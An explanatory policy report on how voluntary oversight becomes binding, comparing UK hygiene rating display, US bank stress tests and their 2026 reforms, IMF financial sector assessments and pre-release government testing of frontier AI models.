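# How voluntary oversight becomes binding: bank stress tests, cybersecurity frameworks and frontier AI evaluations

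## What counts as voluntary, binding, and in between

Many tools that governments use to oversee companies began as optional. For example, a bank supervisor tries a new kind of test on a few willing banks, a standards agency publishes a cybersecurity framework that firms may adopt or ignore, or a government asks the developer of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model for access to it before release. Some of these tools later became conditions of doing business. Others stalled, and governments withdrew a few that had already become compulsory. Hardening is the change of an oversight tool from voluntary to compulsory, whether in law or only in practice.

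Whether voluntary oversight will become binding is now an open question for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. In the United States, the government tests these models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. Banking and cybersecurity went through comparable changes earlier, and their experience is relevant to what would happen if governments made this testing compulsory.

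### Optional, compulsory, and compulsory in practice

Restaurants in the United Kingdom receive hygiene ratings that they may choose whether to display in England but must display in Wales and Northern Ireland. An environmental health officer inspects the kitchen and scores it from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good), and the business receives a sticker with the score. The scheme began in 2010. Wales put it into statute in 2013 and Northern Ireland in 2016, and businesses there must show the sticker at or near each entrance. The Food Standards Agency's *Value of FHRS Local Authority research* describes officers using fixed penalty notices against businesses that do not. CIEH, the professional body for environmental health, reports on its page *Mandatory display of food hygiene ratings* that 69% of businesses display their ratings in England, compared with 92% in Wales and 91%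 in Northern Ireland. The gap is large, but CIEH campaigns for compulsory display, and a comparison between countries cannot isolate the effect of the law.

The Welsh rule is a binding requirement, meaning a legal duty with a penalty or a loss of permission for failing to meet it. The English arrangement is legally like a voluntary pilot, meaning a supervisory exercise or framework that a firm may decline without legal penalty. Authorities usually run pilots to test a method. Display in Wales was also optional until the statute, so the first years were in effect a trial run.

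A de facto requirement is voluntary in law, but firms cannot in practice refuse it, because buyers, courts or officials penalise refusal. Winders's *Deliveroo food hygiene rating policy* describes one example. The delivery platform Deliveroo has told restaurants that they need a rating of at least 2 to sell through it. An existing partner that drops to 1 can stay for a time if it documents its improvements or arranges a re-inspection; otherwise Deliveroo removes it. No statute sets that minimum. Whether such a requirement binds a firm in practice depends on how much refusing would hurt that firm. A kitchen that relies on deliveries effectively has to comply, while for a pub with a full dining room the policy is at most an inconvenience.

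Refusing to follow a voluntary rule can hurt a firm even when nobody sets out to coerce it. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* draws on interviews with 135 officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners across eight areas of US regulation. It examines guidance, the legally non-binding documents in which an agency explains how it reads the law. Firms often follow guidance as if it were binding, and Parrillo traces this to the structure of regulation. A firm that needs a permit will not risk annoying the agency that grants it. A firm under constant monitoring will sooner or later break some complicated rule, so it follows guidance to build up goodwill beforehand. Compliance officers' careers depend on good relations with regulators. An enforcement case costs money even when the firm wins. The agency could relieve the pressure by granting exceptions, but when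 one firm gets an exception, its competitors protest and then ask for the same.

Interviews cannot measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and it complicates comparisons between industries. A bank needs its supervisor's approval for much of what it does, so it has far less room to decline a "voluntary" exercise than a software company that needs no licence to ship a product.

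### Obligation, precision and delegation

The word "binding" also covers several things that can change separately. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, with three co-authors, worked out the usual way of telling them apart. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, place a rule on three scales:

- Obligation: how far the rule legally binds those it addresses.
- Precision: how unambiguously it defines the conduct that it requires, allows or forbids.
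- Delegation: how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Hard law scores high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, binds firms in vague terms and leaves courts to interpret them. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority to apply it.

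On these scales, the Welsh sticker law mainly added obligation, because inspectors already gave the scores and the scores were already definite. AI laws can work differently. Several of the US state bills that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares would require a developer to publish a safety framework, meaning the company's own rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Such a law can firmly require a framework but leave much of its content to the company.

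Hardness is also separate from strictness. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty, and a precise rule does not always constrain behavior more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less. A "drive slowly" sign will slow them down, but a speed limit of 55 will not.

Some lawyers reject the idea that law comes in degrees. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes a long dispute over this. Legal positivists hold that law is binding by definition, which makes "soft law" a contradiction in terms. Rationalists answer that states choose binding language to show they are serious, since breaking a binding promise does more damage to their reputation. Constructivists focus on how rules work once they are in force, and point out that even domestic statutes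 vary widely in their effect on behaviour. Both legal status and practical effect matter for the oversight of firms, because a judge has to decide whether a rule was binding and a compliance department needs to know what will happen if the firm ignores it.

Scholars also disagree about whether soft law tends to harden. Gruchalla-Wesierski, in *A Framework for Understanding “Soft Law”*, held that the mere presence of soft law promotes a trend towards hardening. Shaffer and Pollack found that states also promote soft norms to undermine binding rules they dislike, and that hard regimes can soften as a result. All of this theory concerns relations between states, which have no central enforcer. A company inside one country faces courts and regulators with real powers, so an oversight tool may harden faster there than a treaty would.

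### Five routes to a requirement

A voluntary tool can become harder to refuse through a statute, a regulator's rule, government purchasing, the courts and insurers, or official pressure from an unrelated area. Only statutes and rules make the tool itself binding. The other routes leave it legally voluntary but add to the consequences of refusing it.

A statute needs a legislative majority, so it is slow to pass and hard to undo. In some fields, only a statute will suffice. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that US agencies could not set up an approval system for AI models under their existing authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. A statute normally stays in force until another statute repeals it, though a court can strike it down, it can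 expire, and federal law can displace state laws.

A regulator that already has statutory power can write the tool into a rule. US agencies must generally publish a proposal and invite public comment first, which *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* notes is much more onerous than issuing guidance. Agencies often avoid drafting the requirements themselves by citing in the rule a standard that a private organisation wrote. *Incorporation by Reference*, from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains that the cited standard then becomes a mandatory regulation. Federal policy encourages this by directing agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to government-written ones unless that is impracticable or conflicts with their mission.

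A petition summarised in the Federal Register distinguishes between rules that require a particular standard and rules that accept it as one way to comply. Under the second kind, a firm may do something else if it can satisfy the regulator that the alternative is good enough. Reversing a rule takes a new rulemaking or a successful court challenge. Mark and Scher doubt that this process can keep pace with AI, and the doubt applies as much to loosening an outdated rule as to adopting a new one.

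Governments can also make a voluntary standard more binding as customers, by making it a condition of a contract. US policy has long encouraged this. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) quotes a 1993 federal circular that told agencies to rely on voluntary standards in procurement and regulation whenever feasible. A contract clause applies only to firms that want the government's business, and to their suppliers if the main contractors pass it down. Its effect depends on what proof the agency demands. Under self-attestation, a firm states that it meets the standard and no outsider checks, while certification requires an assessor to check. The agency can waive the clause or leave it out of the next contract.

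A voluntary framework can become binding through the courts. When an injured party sues after an accident or a data breach, the court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. The claimant's lawyers can cite a published framework, even one labelled voluntary, as evidence of what reasonable care requires, especially if the defendant's competitors followed it. If judges accept that argument often enough, the framework becomes the standard of care, though a firm may not learn what the standard is until it has lost a case. Insurers can have a similar effect sooner by asking applicants whether they follow the framework and charging more if they don't. Legislatures sometimes add a safe harbour, which gives legal protection to firms that follow a named standard. Firms can choose not to follow the standard, but they then go without that protection. A later or higher court can take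 a different view, a legislature can override the courts, and an insurer can change its application form at the next renewal.

Officials may also use an unrelated power against firms that decline. They need only discretion over something such as a grant, a visa or an export licence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites the Compact for Higher Education, which US universities were formally free to refuse, but which came with explicit and implicit threats over funding and visas. Officials intend this pressure, unlike the pressure Parrillo describes in his account of guidance. Critics already see the pattern in AI. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions...*, finds de facto licensing in the arrangements under Executive Order 14409, though HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), reads the order as creating a voluntary review of up to 30 days and no licensing duty.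 Discretion is the fastest way both to impose pressure and to remove it. An official can lift the pressure as quickly as it came, or a court can find that the power does not extend that far, so firms have little basis for planning.

### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might place a model in a mock company network and count the machines it breaks into without help, or spend days trying to persuade it to give instructions it should refuse. The company that built the model runs its own tests, usually under its safety framework, and a government institute may run others. In the United States, that institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements to assess models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google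 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release. Letting an outside body test a model before release is called pre-deployment access. Independent auditors and research groups also run evaluations, and CSIS found legislators divided over whether to require them. A "binding evaluation" could mean a duty to run tests, to let an outsider run them, to publish the results, or to hold back a model that does badly. A law can impose any one of these duties without the others.

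### Ratchets, early joiners and candour

Hardening may also change how the rules develop and how firms behave, through two effects that are both called ratchets. The policy ratchet is the tendency of requirements, once adopted, to tighten more easily than they loosen. No official wants to be the one who relaxed a rule the year before a disaster, and firms that have paid to comply may see no reason to spare their rivals the expense. The incentive ratchet, which economists have modelled formally, arises when good results today raise future targets, which leads firms to hold back or hide what they can do. A salesperson who beats the December quota and gets a higher one in January learns to save a few sales for the new year. Similarly, an AI company that completes a demanding safety test in two weeks might find that the next rule allows only two weeks.

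Early-participant advantage is what a firm gains over later entrants by joining a scheme while it is still voluntary. The firm can learn the method before mistakes count, and it may get to shape the method. According to one theory of self-regulation, it may even head off a harsher law. CSIS reports that the state AI bills which mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. This is consistent with early movers having influence, though legislators may simply have preferred modest bills. Just Security worries that leading AI firms will help write rules that entrench their position while smaller companies struggle to catch up. Joining early can also be a mistake, because it exposes weaknesses that a firm could have kept hidden by staying out.

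Candour is a firm's willingness to show an overseer unfavourable information that the overseer could not easily find alone. The fear is that a company that volunteers a bad result during a pilot will hide the same result once it could lose its licence over it. A law that makes businesses display their food hygiene ratings puts more bad scores in public view, but it doesn't require candour, because the inspector already knows the score and can easily check that it is displayed. IFST's *Display of food hygiene ratings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* reports that under England's voluntary scheme, 67% of businesses with the top score display it, against 28% of those that scored between 0 and 3. A display law would close that gap, but it would do nothing to encourage a chef to tell the inspector about mice that the inspection missed, which is the kind of disclosure that takes candour.

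## US bank stress tests, 2009 to 2026

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a specified severe recession or market shock, and how much it would have left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, mainly shareholders' equity. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $90 of deposits and $10 of equity can write off $10 of loans before its depositors' money is at risk.

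The American tests were compulsory for the banks from the start, although they are often described as a voluntary trial that Congress later made compulsory. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, which also supervises the largest banking groups) and other regulators launched the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, or SCAP. The Federal Reserve's *Board publishes white paper on process and methodologies* (2009) shows that every US bank holding company with more than $100 billion in assets had to take part, which meant 19 firms. The voluntary forerunner was the banks' own internal stress testing, in which each bank picked its scenarios and did not have to publish the results.

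SCAP was an ad hoc emergency measure. Congress and the Fed then made oversight stricter by requiring yearly tests, and the Fed went further in 2020 by tying each bank's capital requirement directly to its result. Since 2018, Congress and the Fed have also loosened parts of the system, and the banks have gained a say in how the Fed tests them.

### The emergency test of 2009

Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury during the crisis. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) writes that by the fall of 2008 investors doubted that large banks could survive their mortgage losses. The banks' holdings were so complex that investors gave little weight to the banks' assurances. Investors assumed the worst and sold bank shares, and the lower share prices made it harder for banks to raise the capital that might have calmed investors.

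The regulators started with two scenarios, a baseline taken from the consensus of private forecasters and a more adverse case with a deeper and longer recession (Federal Reserve, 2009). The adverse case included a further steep fall in house prices because investors feared housing losses most.

Next, the regulators converted the scenario into losses. They estimated a range of loss rates for each category of loan, then discussed each bank's particular holdings with it over several exchanges. At a 20% loss rate, for example, a $50 billion credit card portfolio would lose $10 billion. The banks supplied data and modelling assumptions, and supervisors checked both. Barr considers that check essential to the estimates' credibility.

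On May 7 the Fed published the results for each bank by name. In the adverse scenario, the 19 firms would lose about $599 billion over 2009 and 2010. Loans accounted for roughly $455 billion of that, according to the official summary reproduced by Calculated Risk (2009), an economics blog. Earnings, reserves and existing equity could absorb most of these losses, but ten of the banks would still have had too little capital. The regulators told them to raise a combined $75 billion within six months, and nine had raised their share from private sources by the deadline.

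Bank shares had swung on rumours about the results but recovered after publication, and the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default returned to its level before the acute stage of the crisis. Barr calls the exercise "remarkably successful". But another agency was also guaranteeing banks' funding, and the Fed had expanded its own emergency help, so nobody can say how much of the recovery came from the test.

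Congress had also already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that did badly and could not raise enough from investors. Kathryn Judge, a legal scholar, considers this funding critical to the rigour of the test. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study that Microsoft published, she explains that bank regulators usually hesitate to run any public exercise that might expose a weak bank unless they can contain the fallout. The bad news can itself cause a run. When the results came out, 18 of the 19 firms had already taken public money, just under $190 billion in total.

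Judge wrote the study to help people who design AI tests, but the comparison with banks is hard to apply on this point. A government that publishes a dangerous weakness in a frontier model has no fund that can repair the model. It depends on the developer to fix the weakness or withhold the model, and may have good reason to keep the finding quiet until then.

### Annual tests and the power to block dividends

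The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation, made stress tests a permanent requirement for large banks. In 2011 the Fed added the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), a yearly review of each bank's capital plan. Banks submitted plans that included their dividends and share buybacks, and the Fed could object to a plan and restrict those payments.

The Fed could object on quantitative grounds if the bank would have too little capital left after the hypothetical recession, or on qualitative grounds if it thought the bank was bad at judging its own risks. It could therefore stop a bank with plenty of capital from paying its shareholders as planned.

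The method of estimating losses also changed. In 2009, the estimates came partly from discussions with the banks. Under Dodd-Frank, the Fed projected most losses with its own models, using detailed data that the banks had to report, so it relied less on banks to be candid about how bad their loans were. For CCAR, each bank also ran the scenario through its internal models, and supervisors used the results to judge how well the bank understood its own business.

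The Fed also designed its scenarios to be harsher in good times. Unemployment in the severe scenario must peak at 10% or more, so the rise is larger when actual unemployment is lower. From 4.5%, for example, it must rise by at least 5.5 percentage points. This is meant to offset borrowers' tendency to look safest at the top of a boom. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.

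Large banks' common equity rose from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets after the crisis to 12% or more. Barr says the stress test contributed directly to this increase. It probably did, but international capital standards also rose in the same period, so the test's own effect is hard to isolate.

### How the stress capital buffer works

Banks complained that CCAR ran separately from their ordinary capital requirements and that they could not predict its results. They said that having to commit to their payouts in advance led them to pay out less and hold more capital than they otherwise would have. The Fed responded in 2020 with the stress capital buffer, which converts a bank's test result into part of its capital requirement.

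The calculation uses the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is essentially shareholders' equity divided by risk-weighted assets. Safer assets count for less in the denominator. As the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains, US Treasury securities count at 0% of their value, most mortgages at 50% and most corporate loans at 100%. The buffer is the larger of two amounts:

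- the largest projected fall in the ratio during the test, plus four quarters of planned dividends, also as a share of risk-weighted assets; or
- 2.5%.

The bank's full requirement is a minimum of 4.5%, plus the buffer, plus a surcharge if it is one of the eight US banks that regulators class as globally important. The table shows the calculation for two hypothetical banks.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
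|---|---|---|
| Ratio before the test | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Lowest ratio during the test | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| Fall in the ratio | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Four quarters of dividends | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Fall plus dividends | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| **Stress capital buffer** | **3.4%** | **2.5%** |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Surcharge | 1.5% | none |
| **Total requirement** | **9.4%** | **7.0%** |

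Bank B's own figure is only 1.7 points, so the 2.5% floor applies instead. ABA Banking Journal (2024), in its account of the Fed's announcement, correctly describes a buffer that is "at least 2.5%". Summaries of the rule sometimes wrongly add 2.5% to every bank's test result, which would raise Bank B's requirement to 8.7%.

Small changes in test results can change a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars. If Bank A has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is $34 billion. If next year's test shows a fall of 3.8 percentage points instead of 2.8, the bank would need another $10 billion of equity to meet its requirement. A better result lowers the requirement, down to the floor. Banks therefore have a strong incentive to look stronger than they are. They have no reason to hide their strength, as a salesperson might if high sales this year would raise next year's quota.

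### What the Fed and Congress loosened

Tests for some banks became lighter before the buffer arrived. In 2018 Congress raised the general size threshold for the stricter rules on large banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, but let the Fed decide whether to apply them to banks with more than $100 billion. Feldberg (2024) says in *Stress Testing*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that these changes significantly reduced the number of banks tested. Many of the smaller banks that remain now take part only every other year, which is why there were 22 banks in the 2025 test and 32 in 2026.

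The Fed dropped the qualitative objection, which banks had called subjective, in 2020. When it introduced the stress capital buffer that year, it moved its assessment of capital planning into ordinary supervisory exams. Supervisors could still criticise a bank's planning, but they could no longer use CCAR to block a dividend because of it. Barr now thinks the 2020 changes may have reduced the exercise's value. They narrowed the facts the Fed could consider when judging whether a particular bank had enough capital.

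This history runs against the policy ratchet. Greg Feldberg, who worked on the 2009 test as a Fed analyst, told the subcommittee that bank rules tend to go through a cycle. Officials tighten them after a disaster, but then the economy recovers, the people in charge move on, and the industry regains its influence while "voices of caution are dimmed". He noted that calls for looser bank rules had last been as strong in the mid-2000s, about as long after the savings and loan crisis as 2024 was after the financial crisis. One country's experience cannot establish a general cycle, but it shows that a requirement written into law can loosen within a decade.

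It is less clear that the loosening did much harm. Feldberg thought that Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, would probably have chosen different funding or different liquid assets if a liquidity rule for larger banks had applied to it, but that a stress test might not have helped. Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, calculated that even a test with rising interest rates would not necessarily have raised the bank's capital requirement, because higher rates would also have increased its projected income. Feldberg remarked that Covas might be arguing in his employers' interest but conceded that he had a point. Large banks' capital also did not fall noticeably after 2018. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the combined capital ratio of the 32 banks in the latest test was 12.8% at the end of 2025, in line with the past decade.

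### The banks' lawsuit and the rules of 2026

In December 2024 several bank trade associations sued the Fed. They argued that the tests were opaque and that the Fed should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment.

The banks had asked for a more predictable capital requirement, and the 2020 buffer that gave them one also strengthened their legal argument for demanding to see how the Fed calculated it. The duty to invite public comment applies to rules, and a model that calculates a bank's capital requirement looks much more like a rule than a supervisor's private judgement does. Barr, who opposes publishing the models, argues that the legal justification for putting them out for comment would disappear if the test no longer fed into the buffer.

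The Fed chose to change its rules. It announced that it would disclose its models and take comments on them, partly, Barr says, because it expected the suit. In April 2025 it proposed to average each bank's results over two years. In October 2025 it published the models and proposed to invite comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. Fed staff explained that the test would start from banks' balance sheets on September 30 instead of December 31 to allow time for this (Federal Reserve, 2025).

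The Federal Reserve then voted in February to freeze the existing buffers until 2027 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said waiting would allow the Fed to correct any deficiencies the public found in the models. Barr dissented, calling the frozen buffers outdated, and wanted the Fed to use the 2026 test, as its rules normally required (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). The Fed still ran that test, but the results did not affect any bank's requirement.

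On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board adopted both reforms by 6 votes to 1, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported. Barr cast the vote against. At the end of 2026 the position is this:

- The stress capital buffers in force are the ones that took effect in October 2025.
- In 2027 the Fed will calculate new buffers, with models that it has revised in light of public comments.
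- Each year the Fed will take comments on its scenarios and on major model changes before it uses them.
- From the 2028 test onwards, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's two latest results.

The stress test itself remains compulsory, and its results will still determine the buffer. The 2.5% floor also remains.

### Whether averaging makes the test weaker

The Fed expects its changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of the requirements by about 50% without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Averaging results over two years would produce a similar reduction on its own, because consecutive averages have one test in common. The change between them is half the difference between the newest result and the result from two years earlier, so if results vary without a trend,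 the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging.

If results do follow a trend, averaging delays the adjustment. Suppose Bank A's projected fall rises from 2.8 points to 3.8 and stays there. Its buffer would rise from 3.4% to 4.4% at once under the old method, but under the new one it would reach 3.9% in the first year and 4.4% in the second. For that first year, the bank could hold $5 billion less than the latest test implied.

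The Levy Economics Institute argues that this delay could come at a bad time. Across all the banks, the projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026, so for now averaging would make requirements slightly stricter than using the latest test alone. But the institute attributes much of this change to high interest rates. The test counts the extra income high rates bring to banks, but only some of the losses they cause on bonds and loans the banks already hold. If the Fed corrected this, the projected falls would grow, and averaging would slow the rise in requirements just as the tests revealed the hidden risk.

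### The argument over disclosure

The argument for disclosing the models rests largely on due process. A model error can raise a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars, and the bank cannot show that the model is wrong without seeing it. Outsiders may also find mistakes that the Fed's staff missed. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the final rules, saying that public input would make the tests more accurate and let banks plan their capital more carefully. Both groups represent banks that would benefit from lower requirements, but that does not weaken the fairness argument.

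Barr answers that banks already receive substantial information about the models each year, and that the Fed phases in major changes over two years. He thinks full disclosure amounts to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Senator Elizabeth Warren objected similarly to the Fed's plans in July 2025, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide", according to Banking Dive.

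One of Barr's worries is that banks could game the tests. Once they know which assets a model treats as safer than they are, they can buy those assets and lower their capital requirement without becoming safer. Something like this happened in the late 2010s, when the Fed disclosed less. Some banks bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks could not have afforded to keep renewing them. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, which suggests they can catch some gaming, but only after it has started.

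Barr also expects the comment process to push requirements down, because banks will object to the parts of a model that raise their requirements and stay silent about the parts that underestimate their risks. If the Fed keeps responding to those comments, the rules will loosen over time, in what he calls a "one-way ratchet". Anyone may comment, but few groups that want tougher tests have as much at stake as the banks or as many analysts to study the models.

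A third concern is that the models will stop changing, because every major revision will need a round of public comment. Barr and Feldberg both cite the precedent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies that collapsed in 2008. Congress had required stress tests for both companies, and from 2002 to 2008 the tests showed that they had ample capital. Feldberg quotes a study by three Federal Reserve economists, who found that the companies' supervisor never updated its estimates or added new variables, even as mortgage lending standards changed. They thought one potential reason was that the law required the supervisor to publish the entire model, which made revisions cumbersome. That law also fixed the central stress scenario, whereas the Fed can write a new one every year. The precedent is a reason to worry about slow procedures, but it does not show that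 disclosure alone would make the Fed's test useless.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) said that the Fed's revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital, if used in 2024 or 2025. The Fed said in its proposal that changes to a separate model of bank revenue would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on estimates from the banking industry, and banks would have an incentive to make those estimates optimistic.

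The 2026 test leaves the matter unresolved. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion under the scenario, that their combined capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points, and that every bank would stay above its minimum. That was the smallest fall since the buffer began in 2020. Barr had complained in February that several model changes made this test less severe. But the Fed mostly kept its 2025 models, and it attributed the small fall to higher interest income. The 2027 test will be the first to use models that reflect public comments.

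Barr would instead separate the test from the capital requirement. The Fed would set buffers by a general rule, at 2.5% for most banks and higher for those with large trading businesses, so that total capital did not fall. It could then keep its models confidential, change them quickly and run several scenarios a year, while still publishing each bank's results. In exceptional cases it could order an individual bank to hold more capital. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to stop using the test to set requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The Bank Policy Institute called Barr's approach poor policy and inconsistent with the law. Barr concedes that a general rule would fit each bank's risks less closely than the current buffer does.

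## Two pilots with different outcomes: IMF financial assessments and climate stress tests

Supervisory pilots do not always become requirements. In 1999 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank began offering countries a detailed assessment of their financial systems, and in 2010 the IMF made part of it compulsory for 25 countries and territories. Between 2021 and 2023 the central banks of the UK, the euro area and the US tested how climate change might affect banks. None of those tests became a capital requirement, and US regulators stopped this work in 2025.

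The IMF assesses governments and their regulators, whereas the climate tests covered firms. A state can refuse an IMF assessment far more easily than a bank can refuse its supervisor, so the IMF programme might have seemed less likely to become binding.

### Check-ups that countries could decline

The Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) began after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, it began because the fund's regular consultations with each member about its economic policies, held under Article IV of the fund's founding treaty, did not examine financial sectors well enough. In an FSAP, a team of specialists runs stress tests, compares the country's supervision with international standards and judges whether the authorities could manage a crisis.

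After 12 pilot cases, the IMF and World Bank made the programme permanent but kept participation voluntary. Legally, it was technical assistance, which countries did not have to request.

Many governments requested an assessment, but some of the most important did not. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined the first six years and found that 20–25% of the countries whose financial systems mattered most to others had never been assessed. These included the United States, China and most of the emerging economies of South East Asia. About a third of the countries with signs of a vulnerable financial system had not been assessed either. Lack of capacity at the IMF was not the main reason, because staff said they would postpone other assessments to fit in a major country at short notice.

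These refusals also made many countries that had already taken part reluctant to ask for an update until all the major economies had undergone a first assessment. By June 2005, 11 countries had received updates since the pilot, and only three were systemically important.

Nobody knows whether an IMF assessment of the United States would have given useful warning of the 2008 crisis. The UK had volunteered for one before the crisis, and its government still had to rescue large banks.

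### The 2010 decision

On September 21, 2010, the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments, made stability assessments compulsory for the 25 jurisdictions with the largest and most interconnected financial sectors. Together they held almost 90% of the global financial system. The IMF (2010) attributed the change to the financial crisis, which had started in large, interconnected countries. Each jurisdiction would be assessed every five years, whereas the average gap until then had been six to seven years. A number of directors would have preferred an assessment every three years, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010).

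The 2010 decision turned a promise that most of the affected countries had already made into a legal duty. After the crisis, members of the G20 group of large economies promised to undergo regular assessments, and so did members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Most of the Board's members were on the list of 25. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were not, but they still took part regularly, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*.

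Only part of the programme became compulsory. Detailed grading against international standards stayed voluntary, as did the World Bank's assessments of financial development.

The IMF has extended the list twice. In 2013 it gave more weight to the links through which trouble spreads between countries, and added Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland. The IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021) raised the total to 47, with 32 jurisdictions on a five-year cycle and 15 on a new ten-year cycle. Poland's requirement loosened from a five-year cycle to a ten-year one. For others, even the ten-year cycle was a real change. Before the IMF began an assessment of Slovakia under the ten-year rule, the country had last had one in 2007.

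Countries outside the list can still volunteer. Of the 71 assessments the IMF completed between its 2014 review and the end of 2020, 39 were voluntary.

### A duty without a fine

The decision, as amended in 2021, says that a listed member "shall engage in a financial stability assessment". The member's authorities must consult the IMF and be available for discussions with its staff. The decision sets no fine for refusing and states that it creates no new obligations. Members already had a treaty duty to consult the IMF about their policies, and the IMF's lawyers treated the assessment as one way to carry out that duty. The Board could therefore act without amending the treaty.

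This is weaker than a binding requirement on a firm. The IMF relies mainly on publicly naming countries whose assessments are more than 18 months late. The list the IMF (2025) published in August 2025 named none. By contrast, 13 countries were that late with their general Article IV consultations, including Venezuela, whose consultation was more than 18 years overdue.

That is a good record, though the deadline is generous. An assessment is due by the deadline for the first Article IV consultation after the fifth anniversary of the previous assessment. A country with yearly consultations could go about seven and a half years without an assessment before appearing on the list.

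Countries do not have to follow the advice either. In a 2019 survey for the IMF, national authorities assessed their own progress and said they had mostly implemented 54% of the recommendations and partially implemented another 43%. Countries with compulsory assessments tended to implement slightly fewer recommendations than the rest, and the reason they gave most often was technical disagreement. The difference may have more to do with the size of these countries than with compulsion, since large central banks have many economists who can challenge the IMF's analysis.

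The IMF also depends on governments for information. Nearly all now share confidential supervisory data for the bank stress tests. But some allow access only through a data room, and in some cases national officials have run the IMF's code on data that its staff could not see.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2019 that the assessments of systemically important countries were in-depth and of high quality, but that no major crisis had yet tested the IMF's improvements. The assessments' findings can also become outdated quickly. According to the 2021 review, the IMF's regular country reports referred to an assessment far less often after the first year.

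### How a country controls publication

The US Federal Reserve publishes the stress test results of each bank by name and does not need the bank's consent. The IMF does need a country's consent to publish its assessment. The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) calls publication "voluntary but presumed" and sets out the procedure:

- If the government says nothing before the Board finishes discussing the report, its silence counts as consent.
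- The government can ask for 14 more days, and then for another 14. Silence at the end of either period again counts as consent.
- If the government objects, the IMF does not publish the report, but it issues a statement telling the public about the objection.

A member can choose not to have its silence treated as consent, in which case the IMF needs its explicit agreement. If the member does not reply in time, the IMF still issues a public statement.

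Governments cannot negotiate the text of the report, only what is cut from it. IMF staff are not allowed to show them a draft of the main report, but may share technical notes and the aide-mémoire, a confidential document that contains the recommendations. A government can ask the IMF to delete market-sensitive information or policy plans it has not yet announced, normally within seven days of the Board's discussion. It can also publish a reply alongside the report.

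These rules leave some room for pressure. When IMF staff reviewed the fund's earlier practice, they found that about 5% of deletions and 10% of corrections fell in a grey area and did not fully comply with the rules. The IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) found that the fund publishes nearly all documents that go to its Board, so outright refusal to publish appears to be uncommon.

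### Climate tests at three central banks

Climate scenario analysis estimates how a bank's loans and investments would perform under a given path of global warming and climate policy. It covers physical risk, such as flood damage to mortgaged houses, and transition risk, such as losses on loans to an oil company after a steep rise in carbon taxes. An ordinary stress test can draw on past recessions, but climate scenarios run for decades and describe conditions that no bank has experienced.

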